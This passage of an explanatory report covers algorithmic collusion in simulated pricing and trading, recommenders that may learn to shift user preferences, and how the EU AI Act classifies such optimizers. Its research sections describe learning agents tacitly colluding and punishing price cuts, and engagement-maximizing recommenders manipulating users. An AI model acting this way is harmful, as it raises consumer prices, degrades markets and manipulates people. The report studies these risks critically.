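| 2 | $6.00 | $6.00 | $32.00 | $32.00 |
| 3 | $6.50 | $6.50 | $33.75 | $33.75 |
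| 4 | $7.00 | $7.00 | $35.00 | $35.00 |
| 5 | $7.50 | $7.50 | $35.75 | $35.75 |
| 6 | $8.00 | $8.00 | $36.00 | $36.00 |

By cutting its price, A gains $4.50 on day 1 and loses $7.50 over the next four days. With δ at 0.95, staying at $8 would be worth $720 in A's table and cutting about $717.60, so A leaves its price alone. If B never reacted, cutting every day would be worth $810 and the high price would collapse. If A gave future profit less weight, with δ at 0.5, cutting would be worth more than staying despite the punishment.

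The forced cut is useful because high prices alone prove little. Two badly trained algorithms could be stuck at $8 because they never discovered that undercutting is profitable. Calvano and colleagues found a temporary price war followed by a gradual return to high prices, which is much harder to explain as a failure to learn.

All of this took place in a model market, and real sellers face new competitors, changing demand and customers who shop around. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied an actual market, German gas stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They didn't know which stations had bought it, so they looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Most of these changes came at about the time the software spread.

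Stations that adopt the software may differ from the rest in other ways, for example by facing tougher local competition. To deal with this, the researchers used adoption decisions at the brands' headquarters to predict adoption at individual stations, on the reasoning that headquarters don't decide according to conditions on one street corner. In the 2020 working-paper version, Assad and coauthors estimated that adoption raised margins by 9%, but only where a station had competitors. In markets with two stations, margins did not change if one adopted and rose by 28% if both did. (A margin is only part of the price. If it were 8 cents a liter, a 28% rise would add a little over 2 cents.)

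That pattern is the most persuasive part of the study, because a station with no rivals should also have gained if the software simply predicted demand better. It is consistent with Calvano and colleagues' simulations, but it doesn't show that the German algorithms punished price cuts, because the researchers saw only prices, not the software, and had to infer who used it. They measured higher margins, and collusion is one possible explanation.

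Pricing software can also charge different customers different amounts. According to Fortune (2025), a Consumer Reports experiment found that the delivery company Instacart offered nearly 75% of its grocery items at more than one price, and Instacart has since said it would end the program responsible. Some shoppers pay more and others pay less, so the figure alone doesn't show how much customers lost overall.

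### Trading algorithms in a simulated market

A trader who knows something that others don't can make more money today by buying heavily, but this moves the price, which reveals the information and shrinks the profit for everyone who has it. If all informed traders hold back, they earn more in total.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market with traders that used reinforcement learning. The algorithms traded less aggressively and earned more than they would have under competition, without any agreement or communication. Prices also became less informative, which harms anyone who relies on them.

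Dou and colleagues identify two ways this happens. In one, which resembles the price war in the table, an unusually large price movement suggests that someone has traded too aggressively, and the algorithms respond by trading aggressively for a while. This works only if enough investors pay little attention to information and there is little random trading, since otherwise aggressive trading can't be distinguished from noise.

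Algorithms can also come to trade cautiously without any threat. An algorithm that tries aggressive trading and gets poor results by chance may rate the strategy too low and rarely try it again. The researchers call this flaw over-pruning. If every algorithm makes the same mistake, they all trade cautiously and all profit. In this case the algorithms really are stuck, and a test for punishment alone would not detect this behavior.

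Some people object to calling either of these collusion. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, counts 322 uses of variants of the word and asks how there can be secret agreements without agreements. This objection to the label is fair, and it matters for laws that prohibit agreements, but it doesn't change the simulated result that the traders' profits are too high and prices too uninformative.

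The more serious doubt is whether this happens in real markets. Trading firms use more complicated methods than the simulated traders and compete with many others. Dou and colleagues show that a mechanism is possible under certain conditions, but their experiments don't measure how common those conditions are. The evidence described here includes no study of real trading comparable to the German gasoline study.

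### Do recommenders learn to change what people want?

In the 2022 paper *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Micah Carroll, who also worked on the Twitter study, and other colleagues warned that a recommender that maximizes engagement over a long period has an incentive to make its users easier to please. Suppose someone clicks on 30% of cooking videos and 25% of angry political ones, but would click on 50% of the political ones after a month of watching them. A system that predicts only the next click would show cooking videos, but one that maximizes clicks over a year may show political ones, because changing the person's taste leads to more clicks overall.

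Using simulated users, Carroll and colleagues trained a model of how preferences change and used it to estimate the shifts that a new recommender would cause. They found that penalizing unwanted shifts could prevent manipulative behavior while still producing engagement. Their method would let a company check a recommender before releasing it. The results depend on how well the simulated users resemble real ones, and they are not evidence that any deployed recommender manipulates people.

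Piccardi and colleagues' experiment supports the claim that feeds change people, for one attitude over one week, but the researchers chose what to promote. No experiment described here tests the stronger claim that a recommender has learned to change people because doing so raises its score, so for deployed systems that remains conjecture.

Studies recounted by Milli and colleagues found that viewers often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, which suggests that many were already looking for such material. Many people had previously believed that YouTube's recommendations led viewers step by step toward political extremism. But most of the evidence predates the newer recommenders that train on whole histories of behavior, and these may be better able to learn to lead viewers in this way.

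Platforms could investigate whether feeds change people's tastes by leaving a random group of users on a simpler feed for a year or more and comparing changes in their tastes with changes in other users' tastes. The measures that platforms usually track would not answer this question. Twitter's experiments showed that its ranking kept people on the site longer, but time spent goes up both when a feed suits people's tastes and when it has changed them.

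## Does the EU's definition of an AI system include them?

Most of the AI Act's rules apply only to an "AI system", as defined in Article 3(1). They don't cover an optimizer that falls outside that definition, however much it affects people. Even an optimizer that meets it may carry no duties, as most AI systems don't. The ad ranker easily meets the definition. For software that plans robots' paths or allocates bandwidth, the answer depends on a few confusing paragraphs of official guidance.

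### Seven elements

The European Commission splits the definition into seven elements. The table applies them to a social platform's ad-ranking model.

| Element | How the Commission interprets it | The ad ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Runs on any kind of computer, even a quantum or biological one | Runs in data centers |
| Varying levels of autonomy | Can produce an output that no person controls or specifies exactly | Scores ads without human involvement |
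| May adapt after deployment | Optional, so a system can qualify without learning in use | Keeps training on new clicks and purchases |
| Explicit or implicit objectives | Goals that developers encode, or that arise from training data or use | Predicts clicks and purchases accurately |
| Infers how to generate outputs | Developers built it with AI techniques, such as machine learning | Learned from people's past behavior |
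| Outputs | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | Predicted click and purchase rates |
| Can influence an environment | Affects physical objects or digital spaces | Helps determine which ad appears |

Most elements of the definition exclude very little. As Villalobos-Quesada points out in *The EU AI Act Definition of AI System*, tax calculators and rule-based spell checkers also run on machines, have objectives and produce outputs that influence something. Autonomy excludes little too, because a system can have it even if a person types in every input. The law firm Linklaters observes in *EU – Guidance on “AI systems”* that Microsoft Word also runs without Microsoft intervening. That leaves inference as the element that separates AI from other software.

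The Commission's first draft of the Act would have been easier to apply. According to *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin, 2026), it listed the techniques that counted as AI, including machine learning, general statistical procedures and optimization methods. All five example systems would probably have qualified. Critics objected that a lot of conventional software would have qualified too. A compromise draft from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, replaced the list with explanatory text that named logistic regression, a standard statistical method, as a form of machine learning. The final Act does not name logistic regression.

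### What counts as inference

The Act explains inference in Recital 12, part of its preamble. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but recitals don't create rules themselves. Recital 12 describes inference as both the process of obtaining outputs and the ability to "derive models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data". It names machine learning and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", which work from knowledge people have encoded, as the two families of techniques that make inference possible. Inference has to go beyond basic data processing "by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling". The recital excludes simpler traditional software, as well as systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons".

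The Commission takes the phrase "infers how to generate outputs" to refer mainly to how developers build a system. A model that a company trains once and then freezes can therefore still count as an AI system. This matters for optimizers that operators retrain only occasionally, because between retrainings they apply a fixed calculation to new inputs.

### The four exclusions

The Commission announced its guidelines on the definition in February 2025, and the final version, C(2025) 5053, is dated July 29, 2025. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Paragraphs 40 to 51 describe four kinds of system that fall outside the definition, even though some of them can infer "in a narrow manner". The Commission's general reason for excluding them is that they have a limited capacity to analyze patterns and adjust their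 output autonomously.

The most relevant exclusion covers systems for improving mathematical optimization. Suppose ordinary software searches for a courier's shortest route through ten stops, which can be visited in 3,628,800 orders. An engineer adds a machine-learning model that suggests a decent route of 42 km. The software can now abandon any partial route as soon as it exceeds 42 km, so it finds the same shortest route faster. The Commission describes such aids as "learned approximations, heuristics, or search strategies" and excludes systems that use them to speed up optimization.

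It gives two more examples. One is weather models that use machine learning to approximate complicated processes inside clouds, so that a physics simulation runs faster. The other is a satellite communications system that uses machine learning to predict network traffic and help allocate power and bandwidth, with results similar to those of established methods.

Basic data processing is a more obvious exclusion. This category includes software that follows explicit human instructions without learning, reasoning or modeling at any stage, such as a database that finds last month's customers. A dashboard of sales trends is also excluded if it doesn't recommend which products to promote.

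Classical heuristics are problem-solving rules that people devise from experience. The Commission's example is a chess program that uses minimax, a method that looks several moves ahead and assumes the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program. The program scores the resulting positions with a formula and needs no training data.

The last exclusion, simple prediction, covers systems whose performance "a basic statistical learning rule" could match. For example, one system always predicts that a stock's price will equal its historical average, and another forecasts a store's daily sales of an item from the mean. Analysts use such forecasts as a baseline to judge whether a more advanced model is worthwhile.

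### Optimization on both sides of the line

The first exclusion is hard to reconcile with the rest of the guidelines. In paragraph 24, the Commission gives optimizing a cost function (a measure of how bad a result is) as an example of an AI system's explicit objective. Paragraph 39 lists "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques. But paragraph 42 excludes systems that improve optimization. Linklaters finds this odd because many AI tools just solve optimization problems. Poretschkin adds that training any machine-learning model is itself optimization, since it adjusts the model to minimize its errors.

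Paragraphs 24 and 42 may be compatible, because a system's goal differs from the job machine learning does inside it. Paragraph 39 is harder to reconcile with the exclusions. Data Protection Report notes that the Commission includes expert systems, which apply rules written by specialists, but excludes classical heuristics partly because they rely on rules. The minimax chess program is also a search method, so it seems to fit both the included and excluded categories.

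The Commission treats forecasting just as unevenly. Its examples of AI include software that predicts energy consumption from smart meters, weather forecasts and consumer behavior, but it excludes the satellite system, which predicts demand for network capacity. The two tasks are technically very similar, and the only apparent difference is that the satellite system performs about as well as older methods.

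Paragraph 42 also treats use "for many years" as a sign that a system does only basic data processing. In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, objects that a system's age should be irrelevant. Data Protection Report suggests that age may matter because the Act targets new technologies whose risks nobody fully understands. But an old method can still rank workers unfairly. Ad platforms could also invoke long use, because they have multiplied predicted click rates by predicted purchase rates for over a decade.

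The test for simple prediction has a different problem, because paragraph 49 excludes systems for their performance even if they technically use machine learning. ICCL calls this another strange excuse. Taken literally, the paragraph could treat the same kind of neural network differently at two trading firms. If one network predicts prices well and the other does no better than an average, only the first is clearly an AI system. The second would fall outside the definition because it predicts badly, and the firm might not know this until it had traded on the forecasts for months. The Commission does not say how much better than a simple rule, such as an average, a system must be.

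### Is a regression an AI system?

The biggest argument is over seven words in paragraph 42. The Commission excludes systems that accelerate or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". Linear regression predicts a number by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results. Logistic regression converts such a total into a probability. A shift scheduler might use it like this (the numbers are invented):

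chance of arriving on time = 1 / (1 + e^−(2 − 0.5 × late arrivals last month))

A worker with no late arrivals gets 88%, and one with four gets 50%. Engineers chose the formula and the input, and only the numbers 2 and 0.5 came from the training data. Does a system like that infer anything?

Poretschkin sorts systems by how much the data determine:

- At level 0, people specify the whole calculation, for example by deducting five points for each late arrival.
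- At level 1, data set the numbers in a formula that people chose, as in the scheduler above.
- At level 2, data also select among options that people listed, such as which facts about a worker to include.
- At level 3, data shape the structure itself. A decision tree, for instance, finds its own cut-offs and branches.
- At level 4, the system learns its own way of representing the inputs, as deep neural networks do.

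If paragraph 42 excludes regression, level 1 may be outside the definition, level 2 is uncertain, and levels 3 and 4 are inside. If it doesn't, inference could begin at level 1, because the data still determine the finished model. Poretschkin does not choose between these two readings.

An experiment with credit scores shows how awkward a line between these levels would be. Poretschkin built two scorecards from the same records of 150,000 borrowers. Software chose the facts to include and the cut-offs (which incomes count as low, for example) for the first, and people chose them for the second. Both then used logistic regression. Given a random borrower who defaulted and a random one who didn't, the first scorecard rated the defaulter as riskier 85.2% of the time and the second 85.0%. The automated scorecard is at level 3 and the manual one at level 1, so a line between them would make a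 lender's scorecard an AI system or not depending on whether software or people made those choices, despite almost no difference in accuracy.

In *What are AI systems?*, Meinel, Baum and colleagues (2026) warn that excluding technically simple systems could let companies choose a design to avoid a law (regulatory arbitrage). Their main example is COMPAS, which estimates how likely a person is to reoffend. Software this simple can still have serious consequences, so they propose looking at a system's "limited controllability" instead of its technical complexity.

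### A narrower reading of the exclusion

ICCL argues that the Commission has not excluded regression in general, because paragraph 45 distinguishes adjustments that improve a system's computational performance from adjustments to its "decision making models". A regression that helps a solver run faster is the first kind, but ICCL considers a regression that helps decide whether somebody qualifies for public benefits to be the second kind, and therefore an AI system. Villalobos-Quesada similarly thinks the Commission probably meant to exclude tools that speed up the calculation of regressions, not the regressions themselves.

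This reading is also the best defense of the optimization exclusion as a whole. It excludes the courier's software, where the learned part saves time, but not software in which the learned part affects the decision, so ranking systems would still count as AI systems. In paragraph 37, the Commission says reinforcement learning can optimize personalized content recommendations in search engines and the performance of autonomous vehicles, so it can hardly have meant to exclude everything that optimizes.

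The narrow reading also fits the Act better. The Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, and lenders often do it with logistic regression, so a general exclusion would remove many of the systems that the list appears to target. Fitting a regression is also a form of modeling, and under Recital 12 learning, reasoning or modeling is enough.

Some of the Commission's wording still counts against this reading. Right after mentioning regression, the Commission says that "those models" have the capacity to infer but do not go beyond basic data processing, which sounds like a description of regression models. ICCL objects that this contradicts Recital 12, under which the capacity to infer is what goes beyond basic data processing. The satellite example doesn't fit the reading well either. A traffic forecast gives the system new information, rather than a faster way to reach the same answer,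 and a different forecast may send the bandwidth to a different region.

Villalobos-Quesada tried to classify a real system, SPIDeRR, but could not reach a firm answer. The tool uses logistic regression to estimate a person's chance of having certain rheumatic diseases from an online questionnaire. It inferred its weights during training, but in use it will apply a fixed formula that somebody could calculate by hand. It doesn't match any of the Commission's excluded examples, and the guidelines don't explain how to weigh inference during development against almost none in use. Villalobos-Quesada reports that organizations already treat simple statistical tools as AI to be safe because of such doubts.

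### Courts and amendments

A ruling from the Court of Justice would settle some of this, but the known cases are poorly suited to producing one. The Sofia District Court in Bulgaria has sent the Court several sets of questions about the Act. The first set, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025), is about automated phone bills. It includes whether customers have a right to know how an algorithm calculated a bill and how much the company can charge when a contract ends early. None of the questions concerns the definition of an AI system. In December 2025, the Court rejected a later request involving the same phone company because the request didn't contain enough information (Official Journal, *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II*, 2026).

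A more promising case concerns an expert's report in a dispute between two insurers. According to MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026), the expert enters data into software that uses it to simulate a road accident. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* lists the case as pending. The Bulgarian court asks whether a program that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence" can count as a high-risk AI system, so the EU judges might comment on the definition of an AI system. They could also avoid it by deciding that the relevant high-risk category covers only software used by or for a judicial authority, because a court-appointed expert is not a judicial authority.

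EU lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 without clarifying the definition. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows no change to the wording of Article 3(1).

### The five systems

The ad ranker is clearly an AI system. Large platforms use deep neural networks, which are at the top of Poretschkin's scale, and their outputs are predictions that affect what people see. The auction around them uses simple arithmetic written by engineers, but this probably doesn't exempt the system. Poretschkin argues for examining the entire workflow and assigns it the level of its most inferential part. Data Protection Report also says that systems combining mathematical optimization with other techniques are unlikely to be exempt.

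The trading system very likely qualifies for similar reasons. The Commission contrasts predicting an average price with "more complex time-series forecasting systems", and neural networks trained on market data belong in the second group. Using a fixed formula to split up orders would not change the status of the whole system. The argument for exclusion is stronger if the system relies on a linear regression, but the narrow reading would still include it because its forecast determines what the firm buys and sells.

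The bandwidth allocator is probably not an AI system. It closely resembles the Commission's satellite example, whose reasoning doesn't depend on the network being in space. The operator's position is weaker if the allocator clearly outperforms established methods, because the example assumes similar performance. It is weaker still if the software learns an allocation policy by trial and error instead of passing forecasts to a conventional optimizer. The guidelines also aren't binding, so a court that read Recital 12 literally could decide that a model trained on network data infers how to allocate capacity.

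Whether the robot planner qualifies depends on what the learned part does. If it only helps a conventional solver find collision-free paths sooner, the planner falls outside the definition, like the courier's software. If a neural network trained by reinforcement learning chooses each robot's moves, the planner is almost certainly an AI system, since the Commission's examples include a robot arm trained this way. A planner that forecasts jams and routes robots around them is harder to classify. Its operator could compare it to the satellite system, which also uses learned forecasts to allocate scarce capacity. A regulator could respond by citing the energy example and arguing that the forecasts change where robots go, not just how quickly the software finds a path. The regulator seems to have the better case, especially if the forecasts come from large neural networks like those in *DeepFleet*,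 but an operator could reasonably disagree.

Whether the shift scheduler is an AI system depends on how it is built. A version that uses a neural network to learn from thousands of past shifts is one, and a version that applies a manager's handwritten points table is not. The status of a version based on logistic regression is disputed. Linklaters suggests that such doubts may not matter much in practice, because the heavily regulated uses tend to need sophisticated technology that is clearly AI. That is plausible for many uses, but a regression with a handful of inputs is enough to rank workers, and its simplicity doesn't reduce the harm to a worker who loses shifts because of its score.

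## What duties does the EU AI Act place on them?

Most of the AI Act's duties apply only to uses it classifies as high-risk. Of the five example systems, only the shift scheduler clearly has such a use. The ad ranker can be high-risk for some ads and not others. The trading system is not high-risk, and the robot planner and the bandwidth allocator probably aren't either, although a July 2026 amendment made both harder to classify.

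### Four tiers

The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), a review of the Act's lists of banned and high-risk uses, describes four tiers of risk:

| Tier | What puts a system there | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | A practice that Article 5 bans, such as harmful manipulation | Nobody may sell or use the system for it |
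| High | A safety role in certain regulated products, or a use listed in Annex III | The Act's main duties |
| Transparency | Direct contact with people or synthetic content, as with chatbots and deepfakes | Disclosure |
| Minimal or none | Everything else | Almost nothing |

The main duties fall on the provider, roughly the company that develops a system and releases it under its own name. The provider of a high-risk system has to use training data that meet quality criteria, check the data for bias, write technical documentation and make human oversight possible. It must also run a quality management system, monitor the system after release and report serious incidents. The deployer, the organization that uses the system, has lighter duties. A firm that builds a system for its own use is both provider and deployer.

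Companies must promote "AI literacy" among staff who work with AI, whatever tier the system is in. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July amendment also known as Regulation 2026/1744, weakened this duty. Companies now have to take steps to support literacy but need not guarantee any particular level of it. The Act requires little else for an optimizer in the bottom tier.

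A system can be high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers a system that is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if product law requires an outside body to assess it. Article 6(2) covers a system whose use is listed in Annex III, which has eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Each area contains a closed list of specific uses, and a system that works in the area is covered only if its use is on that list.

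### What the provider intends

A system's risk tier depends mainly on its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. The size of the model doesn't affect the tier.

The most detailed guide to these rules is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission published the draft on May 19 and took comments until July 23. The Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor. As of early December, it does not appear to have done so. Even the final version won't bind courts, but it will probably shape how national authorities apply the rules, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

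A provider can't avoid the high-risk tier just by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service. If its sales material presents a system as suitable for almost anything, the European Commission treats high-risk uses as part of the system's intended purpose, particularly when they are feasible and foreseeable. Human approval doesn't change that purpose either, so a scheduling system that ranks workers by their behavior is high-risk even if a manager approves every roster.

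Article 6(3) exempts some systems that have a listed use but only do narrow or preparatory work, such as sorting school applications by grade level. The provider decides for itself whether its system qualifies, and must document its reasoning and register the system. A system never qualifies if it profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their reliability, interests or behavior.

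Nearly every optimizer that deals with individuals profiles them, but profiling alone does not make a system high-risk. The profiling rule only removes the exemption for systems whose use is already on the high-risk list. A model that predicts whether someone will buy running shoes is profiling that person, but it is still in the bottom tier.

### Shifts, rides and deliveries

Annex III lists ways of managing workers, including making decisions that affect the terms of work, allocating tasks based on "individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics", and monitoring or evaluating performance.

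One of the European Commission's examples closely resembles the shift scheduler. A retail or logistics company uses software that ranks workers for each slot based on their punctuality, no-shows, refused shifts and ratings, and gives the most important shifts to the highest performers. Lower-ranked workers may get fewer shifts, lower variable pay and less predictable hours, and refusing a "priority offer" lowers a worker's rank further. The Commission says this system is high-risk and doesn't qualify for the exemption.

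Other examples show where the boundary lies:

| System | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ride-hailing software that adjusts each driver's pay by ratings and speed | Yes | It sets pay, a basic term of work |
| Scheduler that uses only stated availability and required permits, such as a forklift license | No | The criteria are neutral and tied to the job |
| Delivery software that gives each job to a nearby courier | Generally no | Proximity isn't a personal trait |
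| App that tells couriers where demand will be high | No, if refusals go unrecorded and unpunished | The advice is optional |

Availability and behavior can be hard to tell apart. Suppose neither Ana nor Ben can work on Sunday evenings. Ana marks herself as unavailable, while Ben leaves his calendar open and refuses three Sunday shifts. A scheduler that skips Ana on Sundays uses a neutral criterion, but one that lowers Ben's rank for the whole week evaluates his behavior, so it is high-risk. The distinction is reasonable because Ben loses hours he could have worked. But an employer could get a similar result by reserving the best shifts for people who are always available. The Commission's main safeguard in that case is that neutral criteria must not stand in for protected characteristics.

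A ride-matching system like Lyft's falls between the examples. If its estimate of a driver's future earnings depends only on time and place, the system resembles matching by proximity. If the estimate also depends on how often the driver accepts rides, the system is much closer to the high-risk scheduler.

The Commission adds that software can vary passenger prices without being high-risk, as long as it doesn't influence workers' pay. Ride-hailing software often won't meet that condition, because a driver who earns a share of the fare earns less when the fare falls.

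High-risk status still lets an employer rank people by punctuality, but the provider must test and document the ranking, and somebody must be able to oversee it. These duties don't apply to a scheduler that isn't an AI system, such as one that uses a points table written by a manager.

### One ad engine, several tiers

Annex III names "targeted job advertisements" as part of recruitment, because they affect who hears about a vacancy. It also lists systems intended to influence elections or how people vote. An ad ranker can therefore change tier from one impression to the next:

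| Ad | High-risk delivery? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital's vacancy for a nurse, shown to people the model selects by past behavior | Yes | Targeted job ad that relies on profiling |
| The same vacancy, shown to anyone who visits a nursing website | No | Placement depends on the site, not the person |
| An ad about how good the hospital is to work for, with no vacancy | No | Employer branding |
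| A party's appeal for votes, with optimized targeting | Yes | Intended to influence voting |
| An apartment for rent near the hospital | No | Annex III has no entry for housing ads |
| Running shoes | No | No listed use |

The Act's entry for job ads is one of those that best fit the evidence of skewed delivery. A job ad seems to count as "targeted" even if the advertiser excluded nobody, though a platform might dispute this. The European Commission says that a system placing targeted job ads is always high-risk if it relies on profiling, and it excludes placement by website only where anyone who visits can see the ad.

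The exclusion for employer branding is easier to exploit. The Commission accepts that software may optimize the audience for such ads using engagement and general demographics. A company that is always hiring could advertise its workplace culture, link to its careers page and then fill its vacancies from the people who click. The Commission says the ad must not "in practice relate to a vacancy", but a regulator would have to prove that it did.

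The omission of housing ads is more surprising, because they were the subject of Meta's US settlement. Annex III covers credit scores that affect access to housing, but not the delivery of housing ads. Under strict conditions, the 2026 amendment lets companies process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias in AI systems that aren't high-risk. It also states that this creates no obligation to look for bias. A platform could use that provision to build a version of Meta's correction for European housing ads, but the Act wouldn't require it to.

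### Who intends the job ad?

The platform's ranking model applies the same calculation to a nursing vacancy as to a pair of shoes. Under the Act, a system's purpose is the one its provider intends, and the provider here is the platform, not the advertiser who chose to promote the vacancy.

A platform that offers a special category for job ads, or publishes advice for recruiters, has made its purpose fairly clear. A platform that never mentions jobs but markets its ad system to every kind of business is in a similar position, because of how the European Commission treats broadly marketed systems. Splitting the pipeline into hundreds of models wouldn't change this, because in the draft, several AI systems that jointly influence a decision about an individual count as one.

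The Commission's discussion of credit scores suggests that the entire ad engine need not become high-risk. If a score has several purposes, only the high-risk purpose has to meet the requirements. By analogy, a platform would have to test and document how it delivers job ads but not shoe ads. That separation could be hard with a model like Meta's GEM, which learns from every kind of ad together. Training data from shoe ads also affect its predictions about job ads, so a duty to check the data for bias may reach well beyond job ads.

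A platform could instead ban job ads. An advertiser that ran one anyway might then become the provider under Article 25, which applies to anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider normally has to give the new one documentation and technical access, but it doesn't have to hand over documentation if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The advertiser would then have to document a model it had never seen, which was also the problem with the Texas bill HB 1709.

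A regulator would probably pursue the platform instead, especially if the ban was not enforced. For the largest platforms, that regulator is now the Commission's AI Office. The European Parliament and Council made it solely responsible for supervising AI systems built into these platforms and let it inspect premises, demand explanations and impose fines. The Office will therefore decide most of the hard questions about ad ranking, subject to review by the Court of Justice.

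### What counts as a safety component?

Annex III also lists safety components in critical infrastructure, which includes telecom networks, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. In the draft, the European Commission counts a component only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity, which excludes software that only makes the infrastructure cheaper or more efficient. A member state must also have formally identified the operator as critical.

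A fire alarm controller in a cloud data center is therefore high-risk, but software that optimizes a telecom network or predicts its load is not. The bandwidth allocator nearly fits the second description, and it may not be an AI system at all. Similarly, the Commission treats software that monitors road traffic and adjusts the lights as high-risk, but not a platform that only analyzes traffic flow without triggering changes that could affect safety.

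Some of the examples are hard to reconcile. A translation tool for transport workers is high-risk because it helps control centers and drivers understand one another. Forecasts of imbalances in an electricity grid are not high-risk, even though the Commission accepts that a faulty forecast could affect the grid's stability and interrupt supply. The Commission says the link to harm isn't direct, but a mistranslation doesn't seem a more direct cause of harm than an unstable grid. The draft also classifies only one of two very similar systems as high-risk, though both detect anomalies in grid data to support human decisions.

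Two months later, lawmakers changed the provisions that the draft interprets. Article 3(14) of the Act already offered two ways to be a safety component: having a safety function, or being something whose failure endangers people or property. The European Parliament and Council specified that a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce such dangers. They also added two paragraphs to Article 6:

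- Article 6(1a) says that AI systems used solely for non-safety aspects of "performance optimisation", service efficiency, automation and similar purposes are not safety components.
- Article 6(1b) says that, despite this, an AI system is a safety component if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.

An optimizer's status can depend on both its purpose and the consequences of its failure. Article 6(1a), read alone, appears to exempt optimizers as a class, but Article 6(1b) overrides it.

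Suppose a bandwidth allocator misjudges demand during a soccer match and gives nearly all of an area's capacity to video, so emergency calls from nearby streets fail for ten minutes. The allocator's purpose is efficiency, so the Commission's draft would leave it out. Under Article 6(1b), a regulator could argue that its failure endangered people's health. The operator might reply that a separate mechanism gives emergency calls priority, and the Commission tells regulators to consider backup systems. If that mechanism works, the allocator's mistakes reduce only video quality.

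Under the draft guidelines, an infrastructure component qualifies only if it performs one of six safety functions, which excludes most systems that are dangerous only when they fail. That is hard to reconcile with Article 6(1b). But recital 7 of the amendment says the old definition risked classifying too many systems as high-risk, so lawmakers evidently wanted a narrower category. A court could respect both provisions by applying Article 6(1b) only where failure leads to harm fairly directly. The final guidelines will have to resolve this.

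### Robots in a warehouse

A private warehouse isn't critical infrastructure in this sense, so the robot planner could be high-risk only as a safety component of machinery. If its purpose is to shorten journeys, and separate sensors stop any robot that approaches a person, a bad plan wastes time and Article 6(1a) applies. If the planner itself keeps robots away from people, it is a safety component because its failure would endanger them. It would then be high-risk if machinery law also required an outside assessment.

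Most of the AI Act still wouldn't apply to it directly, because the amendment moved machinery to a section of Annex I for products governed by their own sector's laws. The Commission must now add matching requirements for high-risk AI to the EU's Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by August 2, 2028.

If the same software also manages people, for example by measuring how fast human pickers work or giving the easiest routes to the quickest, it falls under the employment entry. The operator of a warehouse with both robots and human workers may therefore have duties because of the part of the software that handles the workers, even if the part that moves the robots is far more sophisticated.

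### Trading and prices

Annex III has no entry for trading. The nearest entry is credit scoring, which concerns access to essential services such as loans and housing. The European Commission says that buying securities and trading on margin (with borrowed money) are not essential services, so even software that decides whether a customer may borrow to trade falls outside that entry. A model that forecasts prices for its own firm doesn't evaluate a person. It would stay in the bottom tier even if it learned the cautious, profitable trading that Dou and colleagues found in their simulations.

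The list also omits most consumer pricing. It includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not gasoline or grocery prices. The Act therefore places no high-risk duties on the software that Assad and colleagues studied at German gas stations, regardless of its effect on margins.

### New dates

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for regulated products. The European Parliament and Council postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

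A high-risk system already in use on the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An employer that installs a scheduler in November 2027 could therefore keep using it for years without the new duties. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2, 2030 regardless.

This rule is difficult to apply to ad rankers because they train continuously, and it is unclear whether learning from another month of clicks changes a system's design. Replacing many separate prediction systems with one central model, as Meta has done, presumably would change it. Companies that update their optimizers often are therefore more likely to come under the Act than those that leave an old one running. This gives companies a reason to avoid updates, even though the Act is meant to promote safety.

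### Bans on manipulation and exploitation

The bans in Article 5 apply regardless of a system's intended purpose, so they can cover ads and feeds that are not high-risk. One bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Another bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behavior and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

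The Act covers systems that distort people's behavior, whether or not the company intends it. This matters for optimizers because their objectives rarely specify which methods they should use. Suppose an ad ranker learns that people who have just missed a bill payment often click on ads for very expensive loans. It shows them dozens of these ads a week, and some borrow more than they can repay. Nobody at the platform chose to target people in financial trouble, but the system may still be exploiting their economic situation.

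Proving it would be hard. A regulator would have to show that the ranking changed what people did, even though some would have borrowed anyway, and that the ranking, not only the terms of the loan, contributed to the harm. The European Commission says in its review that a ban on these grounds requires a plausible causal link between the AI system and the harm. It was discussing scams, but the same conditions apply here. Under the Act's preamble, common and legitimate advertising practices are not manipulative in themselves.

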